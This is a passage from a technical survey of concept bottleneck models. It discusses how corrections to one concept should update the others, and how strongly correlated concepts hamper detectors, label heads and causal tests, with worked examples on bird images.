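The 0.87 figure is much higher than the probability the model implies. Exact conditioning accounts for every logit that could have produced a "yes". A logit of 0 produces "yes" half the time, so a "yes" is weak evidence of a high logit. Given a yellow breast, the breast logit averages only 0.41, and the exact probability of a yellow belly is 0.57.

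| Rule for a reported yellow breast | Breast logit | Probability of a yellow belly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, no update | – | 0.50 |
| Exact conditioning on the answer | averages 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 95th percentile, if that is 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.77 |
| Edge of the 99% confidence region | 2.58 | 0.87 |
| Logit of a probability of 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 |

The overshoot persists when the logits vary more. As the variances grow with the correlation fixed at 0.8, the exact answer approaches 0.80, while the confidence-region rule approaches 1. Park objects more generally that SCBM updates the other concepts from a chosen point instead of from the revealed concepts, and blames this for a drop in accuracy after the first few corrections on two image datasets. An SCBM correction does not give the model's own p(c_k | c_j, x), although the exaggerated update is not always worse, since concepts may be more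 tightly linked in reality than in the fitted Gaussian.

#### Adding the covariance later, and adding unnamed variables

In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) add concept dependencies to an already trained CBM instead of replacing it. They freeze the CBM, treat its logits as the means, and train only a covariance module. On CUB, training this module with a global covariance took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for an SCBM trained from scratch. Training the CBM itself took 7,204 seconds, so the method saves time only for those who already have one. A variant that simulates corrections during training took 14,084 seconds, longer than training either full model. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which Hoffmann and colleagues note could matter where a regulator has approved the original model. They tested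 the method only on CUB.

Their update uses the same conditional formula but no confidence region. It sets the revealed concept's logit to that of a probability very close to 0 or 1. If we take "very close" to mean 0.99, the belly probability rises to 0.97, the largest overshoot in the table (last row).

SCBM can only relate concepts that are on the list. If the list omits the crown, correcting the breast cannot add information about the crown. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, October 2026) adds unnamed "residual" variables, 20 by default, which have no labels and can encode whatever helps predict the class. One normal distribution covers the concept and residual logits, and the label head receives both. If a residual variable tracks yellow crowns, confirming a yellow breast can raise it through the covariance between the two. With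 CUB's list cut to 22 concepts, this model classified 68% of images correctly before any correction, compared with 49% for SCBM.

The residual variables also let the model predict the class without relying on its concepts. To discourage this, Marcou and colleagues add a loss term that penalises wrong class predictions made after all concepts are set to their true values and the residual variables are updated accordingly. They returned to the 5th and 95th percentiles for converting answers into logits. The covariance matrix grows with the square of the total number of variables, so adding 20 residual variables to 112 concepts raises its number of distinct entries from 6,328 to 8,778.

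They also note a limitation of every Gaussian model of this kind. Two variables can rise and fall together from image to image because their means do, while their covariance within each image stays close to zero. Correcting one variable then has almost no effect on the other. Like a standard CBM, such a model can closely match the class-agnostic probability p(c_k | c_j) and still leave the other concepts almost unchanged when a user corrects one.

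### A mixture of concept profiles

The latent-class model of Park, LC-CBM, from November 2026, has an update that is both exact and fast. It assumes that every image belongs to one of L latent classes, each with a typical profile of concepts such as "black wings and a black body". These are unrelated to the class y that the model has to predict, and no one labels them. Within a latent class z, the concepts are independent. The model does not know which latent class an image belongs to, so it adds them up with weights π_z(x):

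p(c | x) = Σ_z π_z(x) Π_k p(c_k | z, x)

The probability of concept k within latent class z is sigmoid(μ_k(x) + b_zk), where μ_k(x) comes from the image and b_zk, the profile, is a fixed number for each concept and latent class. If the belly is in plain view, μ_k(x) outweighs every profile. With a single latent class, the model reduces to the standard product of independent concepts.

The likelihood is a sum of L products, so it can be computed exactly. If some labels are missing, their factors are left out of the products. The other CBM losses can also skip missing labels, but a chain cannot do so exactly, because each missing concept is an input to all the later ones.

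Revealing concepts changes only the weights of the latent classes. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the user's answers in that latent class, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1:

π_z(x, c_r) = π_z(x) Π_{k in r} p(c_k | z, x) / Σ_z' π_z'(x) Π_{k in r} p(c_k | z', x)

The remaining concepts follow from the new weights:

p(c_k = 1 | c_r, x) = Σ_z π_z(x, c_r) p(c_k = 1 | z, x)

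This applies Bayes' rule exactly. For example, a photograph might leave two latent classes, "mostly yellow" and "mostly dark", equally likely. A mostly yellow bird has a yellow breast with probability 0.9, a yellow belly with probability 0.9 and a black crown with probability 0.2. For a mostly dark bird, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6.

| Answers so far | Weight of "mostly yellow" | Yellow belly | Black crown |
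|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Breast is yellow | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Breast is yellow, belly is not | 0.50 | 0 (revealed) | 0.40 |

A yellow breast makes the mostly yellow profile nine times as likely as the other, which raises the belly's probability to 0.82 and lowers the crown's to 0.24. A belly that is not yellow is equally strong evidence for the other profile, so the second answer cancels the first. The order of the answers makes no difference. If the rest of the photograph had already given the mostly yellow profile a weight of 0.99, a yellow breast would have raised the belly's probability only from 0.892 to 0.899. The strength of the link between breast and belly therefore varies from image to image, even though the profiles are fixed.

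The update can also allow for users who make mistakes. If an answer is wrong with probability ε, Park replaces p(c_k = 1 | z, x) in the weights with the probability that the user *answers* "yes", (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p). With ε = 0.2, the user answers "yes" for the breast with probability 0.74 under one profile and 0.26 under the other. The belly's probability then rises to 0.69 instead of 0.82.

The update is computed exactly, so it is right if the fitted mixture is right. With enough latent classes, a mixture can represent any joint distribution of K yes-or-no concepts, but it could need one class for each of the 2^K combinations. Park chose between 10, 50 and 200 classes. CUB is an unusually easy case because the voted labels give every image of a species the same concepts. Its 200 species have at most 200 distinct concept vectors, so 200 latent classes are enough to store them all. Training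 begins by grouping the training images by their concept labels alone, before the network processes any of them.

The trained model grouped some species into the same latent class. In Park's analysis, one class contains Brewer's and rusty blackbirds, a boat-tailed grackle, an American crow and a groove-billed ani, which are all uniformly black but come from three families. Another contains several gulls and the Laysan albatross. The 112 concepts barely separate the species within either class, so a correction that picks one of these classes does not determine the species.

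The class prediction is approximate. The label head takes a full vector of zeros and ones, so the program draws 10 vectors from each latent class and averages the head's output over them. The computation required for this step grows in proportion to the number of latent classes.

### The cost of Gaussian and latent-class updates

Park timed the concept layers of three models on the same graphics card, with 256 image features and 200 classes. The intervention time is the time taken to reveal 10 concepts in each of 512 images and predict the classes again. SCBM is the amortised version, and LC-CBM has 10 latent classes.

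| Concepts | Model | Parameters | Training step | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hard CBM | 25,700 | 5.1 ms | 0.8 ms |
| 100 | SCBM | 1.32 million | 10.1 ms | 673 ms |
| 100 | LC-CBM | 29,300 | 11.0 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 900 | Hard CBM | 231,000 | 6.0 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 900 | SCBM | 104 million | 67.6 ms | 1,189 ms |
| 900 | LC-CBM | 243,000 | 11.2 ms | 2.8 ms |

SCBM's parameter count grows with the square of the number of concepts because every entry of the covariance matrix needs its own 256 weights. A global covariance would avoid that growth in weights, but each intervention would still require an optimisation. At 100 concepts, SCBM's training step is slightly faster than LC-CBM's, and it becomes slower only with more concepts.

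Using 10 latent classes slightly favors LC-CBM, since its CUB model needed more. With 200 latent classes and 100 concepts, the layer would have about 97,000 parameters, still less than a tenth of SCBM's, but the label head would process 20 times as many samples. A single user would not notice the gap in intervention time, because SCBM's 673 ms in the table covers 512 images, or 1.3 ms per image. The gap matters for a program that simulates millions of corrections or tries every possible question before choosing one to ask.

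Vandenhirtz and colleagues report that SCBM takes as long as a hard CBM to train and to predict. However, they trained the whole image network, and the time this takes obscures the time taken by the concept layer. Their prediction times also did not include corrections.

### Graphs between concepts

The chain, the Gaussian and the mixture all learn which concepts are related. A designer who already knows some of the relations can instead supply them as a graph, with concepts as nodes and an arrow from concept j to concept k if j may influence k. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses such a graph in a model called CREAM. Influence can run one way, as from "clothes" to "tops" in a dataset of clothing pictures, or both ways, as between the wing and tail colours of a bird. A standard CBM has no arrows between concepts, and an autoregressive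 CBM has an arrow from each concept to every later one.

CREAM splits the image features into one block z_k per concept. It computes each concept's logit from the concept's own block and the blocks of its parents, the concepts with an arrow pointing to it. Masks set all other connections to zero. For exclusive options, such as the possible colours of a tail, a softmax replaces the separate sigmoids, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The distribution over concepts is then

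p(c | x) = Π_groups p(option | x) × Π_others p(c_k | x)

The softmax solves the problem of the bill behind a leaf, because it can put a probability of 0.5 on each of the two bill shapes and 0 on "both" and "neither". It can also be updated exactly when a user rules out an option. If three bill shapes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the user rules out the first, the others rise to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. But the softmax requires exactly one option to hold, so a species whose bill shape is missing from CUB's shortened list of 112 concepts has no correct option unless the designer adds "none of these".

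Outside the exclusive groups, the formula is still a product, so CREAM's concepts are as independent given the image as those of a standard CBM. The arrows let concepts share image features, but they do not make one concept's value an input to another. Correcting one concept therefore changes others only if a separate rule is added. Kalampalikis and colleagues convert the corrected value into a logit, calculate a value for the concept's feature block that would produce that logit, and run the network forwards again from there.

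Suppose the logit for "clothes" is z_clothes = −1, and the logit for "tops" is z_tops + 1.5 z_clothes, with z_tops = 0.5. Both concepts have a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27. If the user reports clothing and the rule sets that logit to 3, z_clothes becomes 3 and the logit for "tops" rises to 5, a probability of 0.99. If the user reports a top instead, only z_tops changes, and "clothes" stays at 0.27, although every top is an item of clothing. The backward step requires each concept to have a single feature of its own and soft values, because many different logits produce the same 0 or 1.

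On CUB, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that CREAM took 2.4 times as long to train as a standard CBM, compared with 9.2 times for SCBM and 14.1 times for the autoregressive model. They had frozen the image network beforehand, so these ratios mostly reflect the concept layers, which probably explains why they are so much higher than those of Vandenhirtz and colleagues.

#### Learned causal graphs

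Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, learn the graph from the training labels and use one concept's value as an input to another. They treat concepts and classes alike, as variables that each have their own image features. During training, the model computes two copies of each variable, one from its image features alone and the other from those features plus the first copies of its parents. This avoids loops while the graph is still changing. Each possible arrow has a trainable strength, whose starting value depends on how much uncertainty about one label remains once the other is known. That uncertainty differs by direction. For example, knowing that an item is a top settles whether it is clothing, but knowing that it is clothing doesn't settle whether it is a top. Training removes weak arrows, and an extra loss term penalises cycles.

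After training, the two copies merge into one graph without cycles:

p(v | x) = Π_i p(v_i | parents of v_i, u_i)

This is a chain with a learned order and most of its links removed. As in a chain, the likelihood of a labelled image is a simple product. A correction to a variable passes along the arrows to its descendants, and it can change other concepts before it reaches the class.

Passing a corrected value along a graph's arrows updates only the descendants of the corrected concept, so it can miss changes that conditioning would make. Suppose "yellow overall" has arrows to "yellow breast" and "yellow belly", and that each is yellow with probability 0.9 if the bird is yellow overall and 0.1 if it is not. Judging from the photograph, the bird is equally likely to be yellow overall or not. If a user reports a yellow breast, the conditional probability of a yellow belly is 0.82, because the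 breast is evidence of the overall colour. But the belly is not a descendant of the breast in the graph, so the correction leaves its probability at 0.5. Obtaining 0.82 requires reasoning backward from the breast to the overall colour, by Bayes' rule or sampling, as in the autoregressive model.

The forward rule instead computes what happens to the model's output when someone sets a variable by hand and cuts the arrows that lead into it, an operation causal researchers write with "do". Dominici and colleagues use this operation to test a model. If "smoking" influences "insurance premium" only through "health", fixing "health" should make the premium insensitive to "smoking". If the premium still changes with "smoking", the model has another path between them. When someone corrects a mistake, their answer is evidence, and the forward rule uses only part of it.

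The arrows in the graph show how the model relates concepts, which may not match how they cause each other in the world. Dominici and colleagues describe a model that predicts heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer, although it is smoking that causes lung cancer. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model causally transparent but not causally reliable when its graph is visible but wrong in this way.

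Learning the graph is slow. Kalampalikis and colleagues could run this model only on CPUs, because its graph operations do not work on GPUs, and found it too slow for CUB. On three smaller tasks, each with at most 11 concepts, training took 2 to 20 times as long as training a standard CBM.

### From one image to a class

Each of these models gives some version of p(c_k | c_j, x). To get from there to the class-specific p(c_k | c_j, y), the model's own p(c | x) can take the place of the product of independent probabilities in the ECBM derivation:

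p(c_k | c_j, y) = [ Σ_n Σ_{all but c_k, c_j} p(y | c) p(c | x_n) ] / [ Σ_n Σ_{all but c_j} p(y | c) p(c | x_n) ]

When p(c_k | c_j, x_n) is averaged over images, those in which concept j or class y is improbable should count for less. For the standard CBM that gives breast and belly probabilities of 0.9 each on half the photographs and 0.1 each on the rest, the correct class-agnostic value is 0.82, whereas a plain average gives 0.5.

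Sampling can replace these sums for every model, as it can for ECBM, and only the way a concept vector is drawn differs. The chain draws its concepts in order, SCBM draws a vector of logits and then samples each concept from its logit, and LC-CBM draws a latent class and then the concepts. Picking images in proportion to p(y | x_n), and dividing each weight by that probability, avoids drawing mostly from images of the wrong species. LC-CBM needs no sampling for the class-agnostic probability, because the probability that two concepts occur together in an image is Σ_z π_z(x) p(c_k | z, x) p(c_j | z, x).

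The formula has to change for models whose class prediction does not depend on the concepts alone. If a model has residual variables, the program has to draw them together with the concepts and use p(y | c, residuals). CREAM's optional side channel carries image features straight to the label head, so p(y | c) becomes p(y | c, x_n). In a causal concept graph, the class is one of the variables, so drawing the whole graph also draws the class. CREAM's main version also trains its label head on soft concepts, so zeros and ones are unlike the inputs the head was trained on.

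For SCBM, the converted probability and the effect of a correction can differ widely. Sampling follows the model's actual joint distribution. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, if all photographs look alike, the sampled class-agnostic probability of a yellow belly given a yellow breast is 0.57. When a user reports a yellow breast to the same model, the probability of a yellow belly rises to 0.87. For LC-CBM, the two probabilities are equal.

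The conversion also hides where a dependence comes from. The standard CBM above, with half its photographs at 0.9 and half at 0.1, has the same p(c) as an LC-CBM shown only photographs with the underside hidden, in which "mostly yellow" and "mostly dark" are equally likely. In both, breast and belly are both yellow with probability 0.41, neither is yellow with probability 0.41, and each mixed combination has probability 0.09. The same label head therefore produces identical values of p(c_k | c_j, y) for every class. But when a user reports a yellow breast, the LC-CBM raises the probability of a yellow belly from 0.5 to 0.82, while the standard CBM does not change its prediction for the belly.

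## Why strongly correlated concepts are hard to tell apart

Two models can have the same values of p(c_k | c_j, y) throughout and still respond differently to a correction. Strongly correlated concepts can create a similar ambiguity within a single model, because the training data may not determine which visual feature a concept detector responds to, or how much each concept should count towards the class.

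### A detector that copies another concept

Suppose that in 95% of images, the bird has both a yellow breast and a yellow belly, or neither. A belly detector that ignores the belly and outputs the true value for the breast is then right in 95% of images. If it instead copies a breast detector that is wrong in 2% of images, it is still right in at least 93%.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) turns this observation into a theorem. In the simplest case, a predictor is given the true value of concept c_j and no direct information about concept c_k. The failure rate α is an upper limit on how often c_k is absent when c_j is present, so p(c_k = 1 | c_j = 1) ≥ 1 − α. The frequency β is a lower limit on how often c_j is present, so p(c_j = 1) ≥ β. Then some predictor of c_k that uses only c_j has an error of at most α + (1 − β).

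The proof constructs the predictor. It outputs 1 for c_k when c_j is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its error is

p(c_j = 1) p(c_k = 0 | c_j = 1) + p(c_j = 0) p(c_k = 1 | c_j = 0)

The first product is at most α, because p(c_j = 1) cannot exceed 1. The second is at most 1 − β, because c_j is absent from at most that share of images.

This bound can be very loose. If 60% of birds have a yellow breast and 95% of those have a yellow belly, the bound allows an error of 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, because it counts every bird without a yellow breast as an error. If only 5% of the birds without a yellow breast have a yellow belly, the actual error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05, which is the share of images in which exactly one of the two concepts is present.

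The full theorem uses s conditions of this kind, such as "if the throat is yellow, so is the belly". The predictor checks them in order, stops at the first one that applies, and outputs 0 if none does. Raman and colleagues bound its error by α + (1 − β)^s. If each known concept is present in half of the images, the second term falls from 0.5 with one known concept to about 0.03 with five.

The proof multiplies the probabilities that each condition fails to apply, which requires the known concepts to be independent. The theorem does not state this requirement, and the bound can fail without it. Suppose the throat, breast and flanks are all yellow in half of the images and none of them are yellow in the other half. The belly is always yellow in the first half and yellow half the time in the second. The formula gives a maximum error of 0 + 0.5³ = 0.125. But no predictor that uses only these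 three concepts can have an error below 0.25, because they give no information about the belly's color within the second half. Without independence, the same procedure guarantees only an error of at most sα plus the probability that no condition applies. The version with one known concept is unaffected, and it is enough for the argument about copying.

The theorem proves that an accurate copier exists, but not that training produces one. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish a copier from a genuine belly detector, but accuracy on the images where the concepts disagree can. In a test set of 5,794 images, concepts that agree 95% of the time disagree in about 290. The copier gets all of these wrong, while a genuine belly detector with the same overall accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the breast, gets about 15 wrong.

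If two concepts always agree, no images show one without the other. Raman and colleagues describe a dataset that contains cherries but no strawberries, so "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together. Swapping the two names would not change any label, so nothing in the labels connects "red" with colour rather than shape. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study this kind of failure more generally in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They show that a model can predict classes accurately from low-quality concepts even when its designer fixes the label head in advance. They also derive conditions under which the data determine both the concepts and the head, and find that existing methods often fail to meet these conditions in practice.

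### Label-head weights that the data cannot determine

Correlation causes a separate problem in the label head, even if every concept detector is perfect. Let the score for a species be w_1 times "yellow breast" plus w_2 times "yellow belly". If the two concepts always agree in training, the head only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1), so its score is 0 or w_1 + w_2. All pairs of weights with the same sum therefore fit the training data equally well.

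The weights matter when a user makes a correction. Suppose the model misses both features and the user corrects only the breast, which changes the concept vector from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

| Weights (breast, belly) | Score with neither | Score with both | Change after correcting the breast alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | 2 | −1 |

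In the last row, a true statement about the bird lowers the score of the correct species. The heads in the first and third rows give the same score to every training image, but an explanation that ranks concepts by their weights would give the breast as the only reason for the prediction in the first row and the belly in the third.

Gradient descent does not resolve the ambiguity. When the two inputs are always equal, both weights receive the same gradient at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Adding a penalty on the squared weights selects (1, 1), because 1² + 1² is smaller than 2² + 0². This makes the result repeatable, but the even split comes from the penalty, not the data.

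The problem is milder once one concept sometimes appears without the other, but it does not vanish. The last column below gives the standard error of each weight in a linear regression on the two concepts, relative to the standard error for uncorrelated concepts, if each concept is present in half of the images. The middle column applies the same rates to a training set of CUB's size.

| Images in which the concepts agree | Disagreements among 5,994 images | Relative standard error of a weight |
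|---|---|---|
| 50% (uncorrelated) | 2,997 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 599 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 300 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 60 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0 | no finite value |

The correction in the example also gives the head an input that was not in its training data. On CUB, a head trained on the true concepts gets at most 200 distinct vectors, so partial corrections will often produce a vector outside that set. A model that represents dependence between concepts, such as Park's, could raise the belly value along with the breast value. If the correction reached (1, 1), the score would be 2 under every set of weights in the table.

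Redundancy also affects other measures of importance. *ReCBM* (2026), a model that refines each concept prediction using the others, scores a concept by multiplying its effect on the class by a measure of how much of its original prediction remains after refinement. The score is meant to favour concepts that the others cannot reconstruct. If two concepts always agree, each can be reconstructed from the other, so both could get a low score even if the pair determines the class.

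The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform almost equally well. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that varying only the linear layer explores a small part of the possible models. The concept detectors can vary too, so two CBMs with the same accuracy may differ both in what a concept detector responds to and in how much that concept affects the prediction.

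### Conditional probability and causal effect

Even an accurate estimate of p(c_k | c_j, y) does not reveal why two concepts occur together. Suppose half of the X-rays in an archive show a lung lesion. A support device appears in 82% of those and in 18% of the others. At least three mechanisms could produce these figures:

- Direct influence: doctors fit devices because of the lesions.
- A common cause: half of the patients have a severe illness, which gives each finding a probability of 0.9. In other patients, each has a probability of 0.1.
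- Selection: the two findings are unrelated among patients, and each occurs in half of them. The archive keeps every X-ray with both findings or neither, but only 22% of those with just one.

The three mechanisms would lead to different outcomes if a treatment removed every lesion and changed nothing else. The share of patients with a device would fall from 50% to 18% under direct influence but stay at 50% under the other two. The conditional probabilities are the same in all three cases, so no model can identify the mechanism from them alone.

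Fixing the class removes dependence that comes from differences between classes, but not dependence from other common causes, such as sex in the orchard oriole. In other tasks, fixing the class can add dependence. Radiologists assign an arthritis grade from what they see in the knee, so selecting only knees of one grade has the same effect as conditioning on the collider in the earlier label-head examples.

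*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) deals with a different common cause, which affects both the image and the annotator's concept labels. In one CUB photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the colour of the scene and its reflections led the annotator to mark the back as definitely green, a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the average for the species is 0.12. A detector trained on such labels can learn to respond to the lighting.

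Their remedy is to average each concept's scores within a species, train a network to predict these averages from the image, and then train the label head on the network's predictions. If lighting and obstructions are unrelated to species, the averaging removes their influence. The species acts as an instrumental variable, which is related to the concept but not to the hidden cause. For the cormorant, the new model gives "green back" a score of 0.11. On CUB, the correct species was among the model's top five for 49.3% of images, up from 39.5%.

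This corrects the relation between images and concept labels, but it does not separate correlated concepts. If "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" have the same average in every species, the network receives identical training targets for both. Like the majority vote, the averages also erase real variation within a species. Bahadori and Heckerman note that spurious correlations among the concepts require a different causal model, and cite earlier work by Goyal and colleagues that proposes one.

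### When removing a concept changes nothing

Changing a concept in the input and observing the output is one way to test whether a model uses that concept. This measures the concept's effect on the model, not its effect on other concepts in the world. Correlated concepts can distort this test too.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on language models that answer questions and explain their answers. They define a concept's causal effect as the average change in the model's distribution of answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, when only that concept's value changes. They estimated this effect on medical questions by having another language model delete one piece of information at a time.

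One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is "noted to be anorexic", insists that she is overweight, and refuses hospital meals. Three models from 2024 or earlier mentioned the eating disorder in all of their explanations, yet deleting it had an effect of only 0.01 to 0.04. The explanations may not be misleading despite this small effect, because, as Matton and colleagues point out, a model could still infer the disorder from the refused meals and her view of her weight. Similarly, a model may infer a person's race from a name after someone deletes the statement of race. When a model can infer the deleted concept from the remaining text, the test underestimates that concept's effect.

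According to Matton and colleagues, replacing a concept's value causes less trouble than deleting it, because the model may use the new value instead of inferring the old one. But a replacement can leave contradictory clues in the text, much as correcting one concept in a CBM can produce an unfamiliar combination of concepts. As future work, they propose changing several correlated concepts together. For example, if a model gives a diagnosis when either of two symptoms is present and a patient has both, deleting one has no effect. Only deleting both reveals that the model uses them.

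The same ambiguity affects an earlier result in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), which examined concepts that an existing method, ConceptSHAP, had extracted from a model that classifies film reviews. Together, the concepts reproduced 84% of the model's predictions, but removing one at a time changed that figure by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Zhao and colleagues attribute such small effects to concepts that merely accompany the real causes, as ice cream sales accompany sunburn because hot weather leads to both. Redundancy could also explain the small effects, since the remaining concepts may supply the information that was removed.

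### Sound inference and substitution

One concept can be useful evidence for another. If a leaf hides a bird's belly, the breast may be the best available evidence of the belly's colour, and a detector that ignored it would be less accurate. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the colour of a hidden tail requires evidence such as the chest, but they argue that detectors should use only the region that shows the concept. Otherwise, an explanation may include "yellow belly" because of a correlated feature rather than the belly itself, and changes elsewhere in the image can alter that prediction.

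Both positions are compatible if the detector relies on the breast only when the belly is hidden. The following comparison of a sound detector and a copier uses the earlier figures and assumes the photograph contains no other useful evidence.

| Photograph | Sound detector's probability of a yellow belly | Copier's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast, yellow belly in view | near 1 | near 1 |
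| Yellow breast, belly hidden | 0.82 | near 1 |
| Yellow breast, white belly in view | near 0 | near 1 |

Raman and colleagues tested a version of the middle row by blacking out parts of birds in CUB photographs. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, and covering a different part changed it by almost as much, 0.107. The gap was wider for everyday objects in the COCO dataset, at 0.144 against 0.095. In one bird photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was blacked out.

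These results show that the detectors can predict a concept without the relevant part, but not that their predictions would stay the same if that part were visible and contradicted the rest of the bird. CUB's voted labels are the same for a whole species, so a detector that recognises the species from the head and body can still predict the tail labels with high confidence when the tail is missing. Training encourages this because the labels stay the same even when the tail is outside the frame. Koh and colleagues accounted for visibility only in corrections, where their simulated user could replace a concept's value only if the part was visible in the image.

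Measuring changes in probability can also hide a detector's use of the right evidence. If covering the belly lowers a logit from 6 to 4, the belly clearly contributed, but the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, therefore measure changes in the logit, which are more sensitive. They compare the effect of removing the region that shows the concept with the effect of removing a control region elsewhere in the same image, because any damage to an image can disturb a prediction.

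EA-CBM uses annotated regions during training. It computes an evidence map for each concept and averages the map to get the concept's logit. Additional loss terms reward evidence inside the concept's annotated region, and one rewards a larger drop in the logit when that region is removed than when a control region is. Across six datasets, removing the annotated region lowered the logit by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Without the loss term for removal, the range was 0.10 to 0.84. Removing control regions lowered the logit by at most 0.21 in either case. Over most of the 0.20 to 3.26 range, the model clearly depends on the annotated region, but the smallest drop is no larger than the largest control drop.

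Yan and colleagues also show that concept accuracy reveals little about the evidence a model uses. On CUB, they trained the same architecture with and without all the region losses. Mean average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks images by each concept, was 32.0% with them and 32.8% without. But the strongest evidence for a concept lay in or near the right body part in 98.4% of cases with the region losses, compared with 17.8% without them.

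Removal and evidence maps cannot replace the test in the last row of the table, where the belly is visible and differs from the breast. Yan and colleagues note that the features at one location can carry information from elsewhere in the image, so evidence that appears to come from the belly may actually come from the breast. Photographs showing such a mismatch are rare when concepts are strongly correlated, but artificial images can provide as many examples as a test requires.

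## Experiments that vary the correlation between concepts

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, made such artificial images with 3D rendering software. Each image shows two to four objects, and the six concepts are their possible shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). Size, material and colour vary at random. The researchers could set how often two shapes appeared together in training, then test the model on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated. A full dataset had 10,000 images. They trained only the concept predictor and averaged the results over three training runs.

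They measured correlation with Pearson's coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated concepts, 1 for concepts that always agree and −1 for concepts that always disagree. If each concept is present in half of the images, two concepts with a coefficient of ρ agree in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the images. The 95% agreement between breast and belly in the earlier copying example corresponds to a coefficient of 0.9.

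### Shapes that appear together

Heidemann and colleagues first varied the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1. The model recognised the torus equally well at every level, but its accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at a lower correlation. They suspect that the absolute number of counterexamples (images that show one shape without the other) matters. At a correlation of 0.9, the full dataset of 10,000 images contains about 500 counterexamples, but a fifth of it contains only about 100.

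They then trained a model for each of the 15 pairs of shapes at a correlation of 1. The table gives five of the results on uncorrelated test images, with the sum of the two accuracies in the last column.

| Pair that always appears together | First shape | Second shape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6% |
| Cube, cone | 45.1% | 99.8% | 144.9% |
| Cone, icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 144.9% |
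| Cube, sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 144.5% |
| Sphere, icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 144.5% |

Heidemann and colleagues conclude that the model learns either one of the two shapes or both of them partially. The sums of the two detectors' accuracies suggest a simpler explanation. Detectors for two concepts with identical training labels learn nearly the same function. On a test image with only one of the two shapes, one detector must then be right and the other wrong. Their accuracies should therefore add up to 100% plus the share of test images that contain both shapes or neither. That share is 44% if images with two, three and four different shapes are equally common, which gives a predicted sum of 144%. The observed sums for all 15 pairs lie between 142.6% and 146.2%.

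At a correlation of 1, training affects only how a fixed total is divided among the concepts. The cone and the torus usually get most of it, probably because their features are distinctive and easy to learn. This account also explains how a detector can do worse than a coin toss. A detector that reports an icosphere whenever a torus is present is right in only 44% of the test images.

The correlation also reduced accuracy on shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy on cylinders dropped to 77.2%, although cylinders were not correlated with anything. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders share visual features, which the network fails to learn if it can detect cubes by looking for tori. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders to 98.3%, but it did not help the correlated pairs, where a gain for one shape came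 with a similar loss for the other.

### Checks that need no uncorrelated test set

Uncorrelated test sets of real photographs rarely exist, so Heidemann and colleagues propose three other checks. One compares a detector's accuracy on images where two concepts agree with its accuracy on images where they disagree. Another removes the object and records whether the prediction changes from present to absent. The third, the pointing game, checks whether the pixel with the most influence on the prediction lies on the object. They tried all three on a model trained with half of the data and a correlation of 0.89 between torus and icosphere. Each check revealed that the model had trouble with icospheres, while ordinary test images with the same correlation did not.

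On CUB, they grouped pairs of concepts by their correlation and found that the detectors made more errors on the rarer combinations. The higher the correlation, the less accurate the detectors were on images with only one of the two concepts. When the correlation was strongly negative, the detectors did worse on images with both concepts or neither.

Two features of CUB limit this check. The check needs images of every kind, so pairs that never occur together, such as two bill shapes, have to be left out. Heidemann and colleagues' chart covers 5,095 of the 6,216 possible pairs. The check also cannot detect a model that recognises the species and outputs that species' voted labels, because those labels are right even for the rarer combinations. The removal test can detect such a model. When Heidemann and colleagues edited the bill out of a bird photograph, their model still described the bill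 with high confidence, and it kept two of its three bill predictions after they removed the whole head.

The checks can also give conflicting results. For German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs were usable, and the digits 1 and 2 were the most strongly correlated of these, at 0.64. Comparing accuracies suggested that the detector for 2 was weaker. But erasing the 2 from a sign changed both predictions, while erasing the 1 barely changed either, which suggests that the detector for 1 was weaker. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features, which pairwise coefficients don't capture, were involved.

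### Giving counterexamples more weight

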